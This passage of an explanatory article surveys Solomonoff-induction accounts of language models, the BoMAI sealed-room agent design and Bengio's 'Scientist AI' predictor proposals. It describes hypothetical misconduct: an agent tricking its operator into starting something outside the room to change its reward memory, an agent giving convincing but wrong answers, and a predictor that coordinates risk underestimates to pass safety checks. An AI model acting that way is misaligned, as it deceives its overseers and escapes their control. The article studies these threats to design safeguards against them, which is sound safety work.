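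The account also has a testable consequence: a model could do very well on broad tests and still fail badly at rare tasks. The bounds in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* allow a network whose total expected loss is only 0.1 bits above the mixture's to have an extra squared error of about 100,000 on a source that supplies one in a million of its training texts.

However, the equation for the loss holds for any network and any training data, so it doesn't explain why transformers get close to the mixture or why predicting text should teach a model to reason. It also has no special connection with Solomonoff's prior. The mixture gives more weight to sources that are common in the training data, while Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to sources with short programs.

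*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues for a closer connection. For a long text of *t* symbols, it derives

$$
M(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) \;\approx\; \frac{t^2}{4(t+1)^2}\;P_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})
$$

where *M* is Solomonoff's prediction and *P* is the language model's. The fraction is the same for every possible next symbol, so it disappears when the predictions are rescaled to add up to one. But the derivation first replaces *M* with a substitute, built from the number of bits that the language model itself needs to encode the text. The same calculation would work for an untrained model. Everything therefore depends on whether the substitute is close to Solomonoff's prior, which a later version of the argument states as an assumption.

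Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested the connection directly in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They gave 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, streams of digits from a known class of 177,591 programs. They compared each model with a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared.

Dominance guarantees that a mixture that gives the counting predictor a weight of 10% never falls more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the counting predictor, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, three models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the counting predictor a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000. Others kept falling further behind. The models also gave some probability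 to continuations that none of the programs could produce.

This is good evidence that these models don't predict as Solomonoff's mixture would. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they approximate a mixture of their training sources. Streams of digits from tiny programs are probably rare in their training data, so that idea allows for poor results here. But unless someone can measure how much weight a task had in training, the same idea can explain almost any failure by the task's rarity, without having predicted it.

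Zenil and colleagues accept that language models may learn procedures that resemble programs, but they argue that training on text alone doesn't amount to Solomonoff induction. In their view, systems that also build and test explicit models, such as programs or equations, are better candidates.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses ideas from AIXI to design an agent, BoMAI, that has no reason to seek power in the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI is designed to maximize only the rewards in the current episode, so nothing the operator does outside afterwards can increase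 them.

BoMAI uses a mixture of hypotheses to decide when to explore. Before each episode, it calculates how much it would expect to learn if a human mentor chose its actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor take over. When the mentor doesn't take over, BoMAI plans with the single most probable model of the world. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of exploring goes to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

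The sealed room is not enough to make BoMAI safe, because the agent might misunderstand where its reward comes from. One model could predict that the reward is the number the operator types, and another that it is the number in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the memory cell.

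Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving less weight to models that use more memory during an episode. A dangerous model has to track how the agent's actions affect the outside world, and how those effects change its reward, while the episode is running, whereas a harmless model can wait until the episode is over to compute what happens in the outside world. If every extra memory cell halves a model's weight, a model that needs 20 more cells gets about a millionth of the weight.

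A severe enough penalty can make the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models as close to one as the designers like. This is easier to prove because BoMAI plans with a single model, so the penalty only has to keep dangerous models from ranking first. In a mixture, they would always keep some influence.

The proof assumes that dangerous models which predict accurately always need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, which is loosely related evidence for this assumption. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. A severe penalty reduces the weight of the true model too. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, a penalty that quarters the weight for each cell instead of halving it makes the true model's starting weight about 10^300 times smaller. The bound on how much BoMAI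 has to explore becomes weaker by a similar factor.

Even a harmless BoMAI would have reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they were correct. BoMAI is also far too slow to run, and Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, the exhaustive search that preceded practical game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. Defining the agent precisely exposed a problem that is easy to miss in an informal description of a sealed room. That makes BoMAI a good example of what unbounded analysis can achieve, though it doesn't show that a practical version would be safe.

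### Keeping many theories in play

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would keep AIXI's mixture of hypotheses but remove the reward. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. As in Solomonoff's prior, a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length in bits. The theories consist of statements in ordinary or formal language, so people could read them more easily than AIXI's programs.

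Bengio and colleagues argue that averaging over theories would make the system safer. Standard training may settle on one explanation even if another fits the data equally well. Suppose one theory predicts that an action is harmless, while another that is 3 bits longer gives it a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The longer theory has a weight of 1/9, so the average risk is about 4.4%. A safety system that blocks any action with a risk above 1% would stop this one, but a system that had settled on the shorter theory would allow it.

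The protection depends on the prior. If the theory that predicts a disaster were 6 bits longer, its weight would be 1/65 and the average risk about 0.6%, so the action would go ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves open how to choose the language that determines these lengths. The neural networks that would generate the theories have so far worked only with fairly short theories in narrow fields, and any theory they don't generate can't contribute to the average.

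*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for the predictor in this design. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so the predictor can treat human statements as evidence without adopting the goals behind them. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

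*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives a theorem that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To pass the safety checks and still cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare among all possible ones, and nothing in the training rewards that pattern. The paper acknowledges that this case rests on its assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

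A forecast can also change what it predicts, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. A predictor that ignored its own influence would be less accurate. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to account for the effects of its answers without choosing answers to bring about those effects.

The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. Its measure of danger is also based on the beliefs an ideal Bayesian would form from the available data, and these may be wrong. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, even a perfect version of the predictor could miss it.

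The design also needs a reliable way to connect words with the world, so that a question about harm means the same thing under every theory the system considers, including theories that describe the world in unfamiliar terms. Bengio and colleagues require the broader pattern of evidence to determine what a statement means, but they don't provide an algorithm for preparing the data so that it does. This resembles the problem of finding diamonds in AIXI's programs. Readable theories should make the problem easier, but averaging over them doesn't solve it.
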